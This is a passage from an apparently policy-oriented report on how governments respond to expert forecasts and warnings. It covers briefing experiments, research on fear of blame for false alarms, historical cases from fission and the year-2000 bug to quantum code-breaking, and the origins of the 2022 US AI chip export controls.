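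The briefings had the most effect on legislators who often supported the same sponsor's other bills. Zelizer points out that this could happen even if everyone learned equally from a briefing. If legislators sign a bill when their support for it reaches 10, and a briefing adds 2, a legislator who starts at 9 will sign but one who starts at 4 won't, even though the briefing moved both equally. A researcher who saw only the signatures would wrongly conclude that the second legislator had ignored the evidence. Like the governments in Jones and Baumgartner's model, individual politicians can absorb much information without any visible change.

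Briefings also influenced legislators who did not attend them. In 2016 Zelizer repeated the experiment in the same legislature, where members shared offices in pairs and their assistants sat in one room. In an interview for *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann 2022), Zelizer said the effect on an office-mate was about 60 percent of the effect on the legislator who was briefed. Two earlier studies with randomised designs, one of which used the random assignment of offices in Congress, had found no sizeable influence of this kind. Zelizer's result may differ because the legislators in that study worked closely together, or because they knew little about veterans' bills.

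Christian Fong studied members of Congress who joined a committee partway through a session, usually because a seat had opened unexpectedly. Fong told Grossmann that colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills voted with that member about four more times over the session. The study supports the idea that a specialist who convinces one trusted legislator can reach several others, though it was not a controlled experiment.

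Legislators' signatures in support of a bill do not ensure that it becomes law. Only six of the 16 bills in Zelizer's study reached the House floor. One bill that did not pass would have helped students in military training keep a state scholarship. It was hard to oppose on principle, but it would have cost at least $200,000 a year.

In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether telling mayors about research findings changed municipal policy. At a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials showing that the letters worked, and mayors took away a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality used such letters.

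Of the municipalities whose mayor had not been invited, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 percent of invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised it by about 4 points on average (0.379 × 10). A similar campaign by specialists would probably have the smaller effect unless they could improve attendance.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the research may not have been what persuaded the mayors. Some may have learned from the session that reminder letters existed, or thought more about tax collection afterwards, and a recommendation without the research might have worked as well. The letters were also unusually easy to adopt because they were cheap and simple, brought in money, and could be introduced without a long legislative fight. In both Brazil and the legislature Zelizer studied, someone had already worked out what to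 do. A forecast that a technology will become dangerous in five years usually comes without a finished proposal.

### The people who hold back warnings

Officials can respond to a warning only if someone gives it. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants and concludes that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they fear blame if nothing happens.

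In the first study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. At that probability, the vaccine is worth buying if the virus would do more than $200 billion of damage. Since the virus would kill millions of people, a government that valued each life at even $200,000 should buy it. But there was a 95 percent chance that no virus would appear and the money would look wasted. On a seven-point scale, participants' willingness to warn averaged 4.56 when the public would know who they were and 5.25 when they could stay anonymous.

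Caviola and colleagues then separated the fear of being wrong from the size of the danger. They asked 539 Americans to imagine warning of a storm with either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but a warning about the first storm will probably look like a false alarm. Participants who imagined the first storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to keep their names out of the warning. Chinese participants in the same experiment were more willing than Americans to pay for both storms.

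The pattern also appeared among people whose warnings matter more. In a similar scenario, 498 elected American local officials considered a loss of local revenue. They preferred anonymity more when the loss was unlikely but severe than when it was likely but smaller, though by only 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers to imagine warning society and government about risks from advanced AI. The researchers worried more about criticism when the risk was unlikely but major (an average score of 3.56) than when it was likely but smaller (2.96). All these decisions were hypothetical, and people with a real job or reputation at stake might be more cautious, or feel a stronger duty to speak.

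Their fear of blame appears to be justified. Participants and a sample of judges and lawyers considered a warning less justifiable when the danger failed to appear, even though the warner could not have known that it would not. The Israeli chief of staff likewise lost credibility after the false alarm of May 1973. These studies tested only blame for people who warn, so they do not show whether voters also blame officials who act on a false alarm.

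Fear of blame could mean that officials hear too little about unlikely disasters, which may be the ones they have prepared for least, and it might also give them a false picture of what a field believes. Suppose that 90 of 100 specialists think a technology has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other ten think it has a 60 percent chance, for an average of 10.5 percent. If all ten of the most worried speak publicly but only nine of the others do, officials will hear 19 warnings with an average of about 34 percent. Officials who take these warnings at face value will overestimate the field's concern, while those who dismiss the speakers as alarmists may miss that nearly everyone else thinks the risk is worth preparing for.

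People were much more willing to warn once others had done so. In Caviola and colleagues' simulation, a few confident people could therefore set off a cascade of warnings. This makes the timing of warnings a poor guide to the evidence. A sudden increase may mean that specialists have learned something new, or only that it has become safer to say what many of them already thought. Even then, the warnings can be independent judgements, and officials would be wrong to dismiss them as copies of the earliest ones.

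Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. Officials cannot check the track record or interests of an anonymous warner, although a system could reveal the warner's expertise and type of employer. A simpler precaution is for warners to say how likely the danger is. When a danger did not appear, participants trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said at the start that it was unlikely but worth addressing.

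### Programmes and forecasts

Nearly all the evidence on how information affects officials' beliefs and actions concerns information about existing programmes. This includes some of the newest work. In an experiment described in *What policymakers want* (2026), policymakers compare pairs of programmes and say which they would test or adopt, while researchers vary details such as the sample size, the cost and whether the evidence comes from a focus group or a randomised trial. A mayor who doubts a study of reminder letters can send some and measure how much money comes in. Officials can't test a forecast of a technology's dangers this way, and may have to decide before the danger is visible.

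*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment in which a warning signal that reduced uncertainty about a dangerous threshold to within 10 percent led people to cooperate and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A signal that reduced it only to within 30 percent did not have this effect. Forecasters can rarely say so precisely where the danger from a new technology begins.

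Nobody appears to have randomly assigned policymakers to receive a forecast about a new technology and then tracked their decisions. Schiff and Schiff's experiment was about a new technology but measured only engagement with an email. Hjort and colleagues tracked a policy decision, but the policy already had a good record. Neither the mayors' session nor Zelizer's briefings faced much organised opposition. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state Zelizer studied represented veterans, so legislators had few other people to ask about the bills. If legislators were warned about a profitable technology, companies would quickly send representatives to respond, and a 15-minute briefing might then have much less effect.

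## Case histories of other technologies: fission, the year-2000 bug, driverless cars and quantum code-breaking

Forecasts about nuclear fission, the year-2000 bug, driverless cars and quantum code-breaking differ in whether they were right and whether governments acted on them. Physicists in 1939 were right that an atomic bomb was possible, but the US government took two years to act on a large scale. Programmers were right that many computers would misread the year 2000, and people still dispute whether the huge repair effort was worth its cost. Companies promised driverless cars by dates that proved years too early, and governments wrote laws with those dates in mind. Cryptographers expect quantum computers to break much of today's encryption, and governments have set deadlines for replacing it although nobody knows when such a machine will exist.

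### Nuclear fission, 1939–42

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. By March 1939 physicists in New York and Paris knew that each split released more neutrons, which might split further atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use such a reaction to make a bomb. He and his allies tried to stop physicists from publishing research on fission. According to a memorandum by Szilard, colleagues in America and England were willing to stop, but the attempt was abandoned because certain French laboratories were not.

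Szilard could not reach President Roosevelt himself, so he relied on people who were better known or better connected. Albert Einstein signed a letter dated 2 August 1939, and Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt's, delivered it 70 days later, on 11 October, after Germany had invaded Poland. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Energy Department history, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with Europe. The Library of Congress (2020) adds that Sachs feared the letter would be overlooked or misunderstood, so he waited until he could present it in person.

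Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next day. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt summed up the aim as making sure the Nazis didn't blow Americans up. On 19 October, he wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board consisting of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the army and navy (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*). The board, called the Uranium Committee, met two days later, according to a timeline in The Spokesman-Review.

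The committee then moved slowly. Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, told its chair, Lyman Briggs, that a chain reaction might need about 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide. He added that nobody could yet confidently forecast whether the experiment would work. In November the committee recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments, but it approved only $6,000 at first, according to *Einstein to Roosevelt, August 2, 1939* (2015), an online account of the letter.

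Briggs had little to justify a larger request. Einstein's letter suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by ship, and it gave no cost or date. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to check this. In July 1941 the committee concluded that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant to make the material would cost £5 million and that a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

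Briggs locked even this British report in a safe without showing it to his committee. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew from Britain in August 1941 to ask why nobody had replied, and he then lobbied American physicists directly. On 9 October, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took the report's conclusions to Roosevelt, who approved a much larger effort. The army took charge in the summer of 1942, and the Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion.

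The Nuclear Museum calls Einstein's letter vital, and the letter did lead to a committee within days. But that committee spent two years on small experiments, and the programme grew only after Britain's MAUD Committee had estimated the size of a bomb, the cost and the date it could be ready. These estimates were rough. The first bomb test came in July 1945, a year and a half after the MAUD date, and the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained several times as much uranium as MAUD had estimated. Szilard had also underestimated the graphite needed for a reactor. The first one, which started in December 1942, used about 350 tonnes. Officials seem to have needed figures they could plan around more than they needed accurate ones, though growing fear of Germany and Japan also made them more willing to spend.

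The physicists' technical forecast was accurate, and the government eventually heeded it. Their other forecast, that Germany might build a bomb first, was wrong, and Einstein came to regret the warning. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as later saying that he would never have lifted a finger had he known that Germany would fail.

### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. Everyone knew exactly when the problem would arrive, which is unusual for a technology forecast. Time's *The History And The Hype* credits the computer scientist Bob Bemer with the first published warnings, in 1971 and 1979, which were mocked. The Pentagon promised in about 1974 to adopt four-digit years, then did nothing. Time also reports that in 1977 Peter de Jager, a new computer operator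 at IBM, told his manager that the banking system he had just started would not work in 2000. The manager laughed and asked how old he was.

De Jager told Columbia Engineering that he grew nervous around 1990, when a system that stored years as one digit failed at the change of decade. In 1993 the trade magazine *Computerworld* published his article on the problem under the title "Doomsday 2000". Some large organisations had already started repairs. The former head of Deloitte Consulting's year-2000 work wrote in Gulf Times that the New York Stock Exchange finished a seven-year, $30 million repair project in 1995. That same year, a British survey found that only 15 percent of senior managers knew about the problem.

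The bug reached the US Congress in 1996. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* describes the next two years:

- **1996:** Senator Robert Bennett identifies the bug as an issue for the next Congress.
- **February and April 1997:** Bennett and a colleague ask six financial regulators about their preparations. Some show little more than general awareness.
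- **July 1997:** Bennett's banking subcommittee holds its first hearing.
- **November 1997:** Bennett proposes a law to make companies disclose how ready they are, and asks President Clinton to appoint a coordinator.
- **February 1998:** Clinton creates a President's Council on the problem.
- **April 1998:** The Senate votes unanimously for a special committee.

Clinton's order came 27 years after Bemer's first published warning and less than two years before the deadline. Bennett had begun with banks because his subcommittee oversaw financial services, and he struggled to reach other industries. Many companies told his staff privately that they would rather pay a regulator's fine than disclose problems and see their share prices fall.

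Quiggin (2005) observes in *The Y2K scare* that by the time politicians took an interest in the year-2000 bug, it was too late for a cheap and complete solution. In 1971 programmers could have used four-digit years in new software at modest cost, but by 1998 they had to search millions of lines of old code.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the problem at $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. The Commerce Department had estimated $114 billion, according to *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* in the Los Angeles Times. Quiggin cites estimates of up to $500 billion worldwide. On 1 January 2000 there were many small faults, including delayed health-insurance payments and a degraded spy satellite, but no serious disruption.

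### Judging a disaster that did not happen

John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, argued in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet outcome showed the repairs had worked. Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted. An uneventful New Year fits both accounts, so resolving the dispute depends on knowing what would have happened with less effort.

Countries that did less about the year-2000 bug are the best available comparison. Italy's official body on the problem first met in February 1999, and Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around New Year. Yet Italy had no serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had not prepared. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have repaired only their critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed.

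The Senate committee admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was somewhat surprising. It suggested that late starters had learned from early ones, had done more in the last two months than anyone realised, and had often just turned their computers' clocks back. These explanations partly reconcile the forecast with the lack of trouble, but they also support Quiggin's case for a cheaper response. If Italy could copy other countries' solutions at the last minute, he asks, why couldn't Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion? Not every country could have waited to copy, however, because somebody had to find the solutions first.

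Some of the evidence against a large effort was available in 1999. Testers had projected that 2 to 3 percent of the chips embedded in equipment such as lifts would fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 they expected only 0.001 percent to fail. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to process dates in the following year. Quiggin points out that nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, and infers that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

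This inference is a little too strong. If critical failures occurred independently and the expected number for 1999 was three, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. Gartner's split would then imply about 5.6 in 2000 (3 × 65/35). Seeing no critical failures in 1999 therefore made hundreds in 2000 very unlikely, but a handful remained possible, and organisations were still making repairs that would reduce the number.

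In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Representative Stephen Horn, who led the House's oversight, argues that the federal money was well spent because private companies had also spent hundreds of millions, and their boards would not have allowed waste. Quiggin's account of incentives undermines this argument. A manager who advised waiting would gain little if nothing went wrong and could face a lawsuit if something did. Advising that everything be repaired carried no risk for the manager, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Companies and governments shared this bias toward repair, so their agreement is weak evidence that the spending was worthwhile.

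A country's year-2000 repairs could also have been worthwhile overall and still included a lot of waste. For example, a country might spend $20 billion repairing critical systems, which prevents $150 billion of expected losses, and $80 billion on everything else, which prevents $20 billion. The whole programme would pass a cost–benefit test, because it would cost $100 billion and prevent $170 billion of losses, but the second part would have wasted $60 billion. Nobody has published figures good enough to separate the two parts for the year-2000 bug. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

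Most people who have judged the year-2000 effort had a stake in the verdict. Koskinen, Horn and the Senate committee were assessing their own work, and Quiggin had argued in the press in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems. Communications of the ACM's *A Tale of Two Thousands* calls the effort both a success and a product of long-term short-sightedness, which seems fair. The fault was real and critical systems needed repair, but the evidence from Italy and from small businesses suggests that English-speaking countries spent far more than they had to.

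### Driverless cars

The forecasts for driverless cars came mainly from companies that hoped to sell them. In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to deliver a self-driving car for ride-hailing services in 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected such cars to provide most of Lyft's rides by that year. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

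Governments responded quickly. Nevada passed a law on driverless cars in 2011, and California followed in 2012, with Brin at the signing. In January 2016 the Obama administration proposed spending nearly $4 billion over ten years on automated vehicles, but Congress never approved the plan. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2017 that would have exempted up to 100,000 cars a year per manufacturer from some existing safety standards. Two months later the British government said it wanted fully self-driving cars on the roads by 2021.

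The dates then slipped. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the Senate never passed the House's bill. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company in 2022. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

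Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. His date was three years too early for a small public service. Forecasts of mass use were much less accurate. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, but driverless cars still provided a small share of rides. Britain passed a comprehensive law on automated vehicles in 2024 and planned to bring it fully into force in 2027, with pilot services beginning in 2026.

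Governments lost little by believing the companies, because most of their early measures permitted testing or funded modest research. California could use its permits for the few cars that did arrive, and withdraw Cruise's when regulators became worried. A wrong forecast of when a technology will arrive does more damage when officials commit to something they cannot easily reverse. In 2018, for example, some opponents of a $5.4 billion public transport plan in Nashville argued that driverless cars would soon make it obsolete. Voters rejected the plan, though they had other reasons, including the taxes it required.

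The missed dates may also have made it harder to get officials' attention later. Congress came close to passing a national law in 2017, when almost no driverless cars existed, but still had not passed one when Waymo reached 400,000 rides a week. Specialists who promise a technology too soon can leave officials less interested in it by the time it works.

### Quantum code-breaking

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. The widely used RSA system relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small objects to calculate, could find these primes quickly.

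Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can choose a number such as 7 and divide its powers (7, 49, 343, 2,401 and so on) by 15. The remainders repeat in the pattern 7, 4, 13, 1, which has a length of four. Half that length is two, and 7 to the power of two is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 give the factors of 15, because 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5. An ordinary computer cannot find the pattern's length for a number with hundreds of digits, but a large enough quantum computer could.

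For two decades this was mainly a research topic. In August 2015 the US National Security Agency announced that it planned to move to encryption that could resist quantum computers. In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, asked cryptographers around the world for replacements. It received 82 proposals, spent years inviting people to break them, and published the first three standards in August 2024. The standards came 30 years after Shor's discovery, but before anyone had built a machine that could use it against real encryption.

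Starting early left time to find mistakes. SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, had been under public scrutiny for five years when two Belgian researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If governments had rushed to adopt it, they would have replaced encryption that was still safe with a weaker scheme.

Officials did not need to know when a quantum computer would arrive to justify a deadline. An opponent can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the danger as a simple inequality:

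x + y > z

Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long it will take to replace the encryption, and z is how long until a quantum computer can break it. If x is 15 years and y is 10, some secrets will be exposed unless such a computer is at least 25 years away. An official who thinks it is probably 20 years away should start now.

In 2022 President Biden set a goal of moving most federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035. The White House later estimated the cost at $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. In November 2024 NIST proposed discouraging the most common forms of today's encryption after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. In 2025 Britain set targets for 2028, 2031 and 2035, and the European Union asked its members to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030. President Trump removed some of Biden's purchasing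 requirements in June 2025 but kept others.

Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break encryption have fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a standard RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, of Google, cut this to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break another common type of encryption in minutes, and the company set itself a deadline of 2029 to finish replacing its own encryption. Existing machines are still far smaller, but the governments that chose a 2035 deadline did so when a large enough machine looked much further off, and a fixed deadline is useful only if officials revise it when the forecast changes.

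### Deadline, cost, agency and messenger

| Case | Deadline | Cost of acting | Agency in charge | Who carried the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | None, but fear of a German bomb | $6,000 at first, $2 billion in the end | None until Roosevelt formed a committee | Refugee physicists, through Einstein and Sachs; later the British government |
| Year-2000 bug | 1 January 2000 | About $100 billion in the US | Bank regulators, then temporary bodies | Programmers, then senators and auditors |
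| Driverless cars | Companies' own dates | Mostly modest | State and national road agencies | Companies that hoped to sell the cars |
| Quantum code-breaking | Official dates, mostly 2030 to 2035 | $7.1 billion for most US federal systems | NIST and the National Security Agency | The agencies' own specialists |

A fixed deadline does not always prompt early action. Everyone knew the date of the year-2000 problem, but most governments ignored the problem until the last few years. The deadline then forced them to act, because nobody could propose another year of study. For quantum code-breaking, officials set their own deadlines, partly by working backwards from how long the repairs would take.

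An agency that already understands the subject seems to matter more than a president's attention. NIST had already run public encryption competitions and could start another without presidential involvement. In 1939 the Bureau of Standards had no experience with uranium, and its director, Briggs, became an obstacle. Bennett had to begin with banks because his subcommittee had authority over nothing else.

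People could also accept or dismiss the same claim depending on who made it. De Jager's manager laughed at him in 1977, but companies listened when auditors threatened not to approve their accounts. Sachs had Roosevelt's trust, which Szilard lacked. But trust was sometimes limited. The Spokesman-Review reports that in July 1940 the FBI declined to give Einstein the security clearance he needed to work on the project he had helped to start.

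The amount of opposition a warning meets may explain the response to it as much as any factor in the table. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, were struck that corporations and governments that routinely oppose environmental precautions championed precautions against the year-2000 bug. One likely reason is that nobody made money from two-digit dates, while consultants and software companies made a great deal from replacing them. Nobody profits much from keeping vulnerable encryption either. Warnings about profitable products have fared much worse, though four cases that differ in so many ways cannot prove which factor matters most.

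### Late lessons and false alarms

The best-known collection of such warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which examines 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A British factory inspector described the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain decided to ban the last common type in 1998. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there. The agency concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these cases than a lack of trusted information. It also noted that the costs of prevention are usually visible and immediate, while the costs of inaction are spread out and come later.

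Officials acted much faster in London in 1854, when the physician John Snow suspected that a water pump was spreading cholera. Most medical authorities rejected his theory, but local officials removed the pump's handle the day after he recommended it. The European Environment Agency points out that removing it by mistake would have caused only some anger and inconvenience. Under the cost–loss rule, the ratio of cost to loss was so low that a minority opinion was enough to justify acting.

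All 14 cases in the 2001 report were real hazards that governments had neglected. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions. People suggested the year-2000 bug, but the editors found no example they considered suitable. Most contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. The contributors knew their subjects well, but had good reason to emphasise warnings that had proved right.

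A second volume, published in 2013, tried to correct this. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and checked the scientific evidence on each. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: a government had imposed a rule or other measure, and later evidence showed with high confidence that the danger was not what officials had suspected. Only four passed. Hansen and Tickner's list classifies the others as follows:

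| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution would have created, or did create, another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced, but the figures do not support so broad a claim. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, and governments had regulated each of them, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also argues that an earlier version of the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The 88 cases are a list of complaints by critics of regulation, so they cannot show what share of all precautions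 was unnecessary.

The review's best evidence is its account of one genuine false alarm. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Ford's experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and Congress provided $135 million. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a possible link to a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

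The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, so vaccinating everyone would have been worth the money if it had more than about a 6 percent chance of preventing a similar loss. Preparing was reasonable given what experts knew at the time, although it turned out to be unnecessary. Officials did less well at choosing which precaution to take. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. Its members feared that distributing the vaccine would then take too long, and some scientists felt that Ford had already made up his mind when he consulted them.

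The press condemned the swine flu programme, but hardly anyone faced blame for overspending on the year-2000 bug. The vaccine appeared to have harmed identifiable people, while the cost of unnecessary computer repairs was spread over millions of customers and taxpayers. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a false alarm when the precaution can hurt someone.

### Warnings that nobody remembers

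The historical record of warnings is biased toward those that officials ignored before a disaster, because these lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books. If officials act on a warning and nothing happens, there may be an argument about waste. Hardly anyone writes about the warnings that officials ignored when no disaster followed.

Suppose that specialists give 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are right, and that governments ignore 900, including 40 of the right ones. Of the 900 ignored warnings, 860, or 96 percent, are wrong. Historians will later find 40 disasters that someone had predicted, and readers may conclude from these cases that governments should listen to ignored specialists. The 40 disasters may still have been worth preventing, but that depends on the cost of acting on all 900 warnings, which readers cannot learn from the remembered cases.

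The bias also affects who becomes famous for a warning. People remember Szilard and Bemer because events proved them right about the technology. The histories omit anyone who warned with equal confidence in 1971 about a computer fault that never mattered, so nobody can compare the two kinds of warning to see what differences an official could have noticed at the time.

A fair sample would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, like Kahn and Wiener's 100 predicted innovations of 1967. For warnings, the list would also need to record whom the specialist told, what precaution they proposed, what it would have cost and what the government did. Nobody appears to have kept such a list for any technology.

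## Case history: AI forecasts and government action, 2022 to 2025

Governments acted on only some of the AI forecasts they heard between 2022 and 2025, so these years allow a slightly fairer comparison than a set of famous warnings that governments ignored. The forecast that most influenced law was that AI becomes predictably more capable as developers use more computing power to train it.

### From scaling laws to the White House

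Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until it makes smaller errors on a large body of data. Researchers call the average error the "loss", and the total number of calculations the "training compute". In January 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei reported that the loss of language models falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. In simplified form, this one was:

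L = k × C^(−0.05)

L is the loss, C is the compute and k is a constant. Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of about 11 percent. While the curve holds, a developer can predict a model's loss before building it. Predicting what the model will be able to do is harder because lower loss tends to go with greater capability but does not always do so, as Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

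In 2020 Ben Buchanan was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he calls the scaling paper probably the strongest technical signal of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 model, released in May 2020, added to the evidence. That August, Buchanan argued in CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* that policymakers paid a lot of attention to data and algorithms but neglected computing power, which gave countries leverage over one another.

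Colleagues were already proposing ways to use that leverage. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Tarun Chhabra co-wrote a CSET report in February 2020 urging allies to coordinate their exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Saif Khan co-wrote one in April on chipmaking equipment. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress had created, also recommended export controls.

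Some CSET researchers doubted that computing power would keep driving progress. In another of the center's papers, they noted that the compute behind record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. They called this trend unsustainable because of cost, hardware and engineering limits. By Heim and Koessler's figures, growth from 2010 to 2024 averaged about fourfold a year. The researchers were right that the fastest pace could not last, but slower growth was enough to produce far more capable models.

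Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden administration in 2021. So did Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. Matheny had earlier directed the intelligence research agency behind the forecasting competition of 2010 to 2015, as *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) records. Specialists usually have to get officials to notice and believe a forecast. These specialists were now officials themselves, though they still needed their superiors' support. Buchanan credits the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, with hearing them out when few people cared about AI.

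Critics saw a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in the AI company Anthropic in early 2021. Anthropic later lobbied to keep the chip controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The CSET group had published its main arguments before Anthropic existed, so the investment cannot explain the idea's origin. But the connection gives officials a reason to examine more closely what the company and its allies asked for afterwards.

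### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related components. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the chip rule covered chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-exchange requirement exempted chips for video games while covering those that work together in large numbers to train AI.

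Rivalry with China explains much of the policy. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC and had pressed the Netherlands to limit exports of chipmaking machines. Earlier attempts to block only military buyers had failed because Chinese policy linked commercial technology so closely to the armed forces. Some former officials told WIRED that they had AGI explicitly in mind, others that they feared automated hacking or AI-designed bioweapons, and others that they were thinking of a supercomputer that helped develop Chinese hypersonic missiles.

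Buchanan says the controls made sense without any assumption about AGI, and that the administration justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Rivalry seems to explain why the administration wanted controls, while the idea about computing power explains why the controls covered chips that ordinary Chinese companies bought to train AI. This interpretation relies partly on the recollections of officials who are proud of the policy, but their reports from 2020 confirm that they held the computing-power idea before the controls.

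House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 was a focusing event that helped with the timing of the controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Biden had approved them by early 2022, while talks with Japan and the Netherlands moved slowly. After Pelosi's visit, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan. A former official said this created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well under way. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. They announced the policy seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots cannot explain it.

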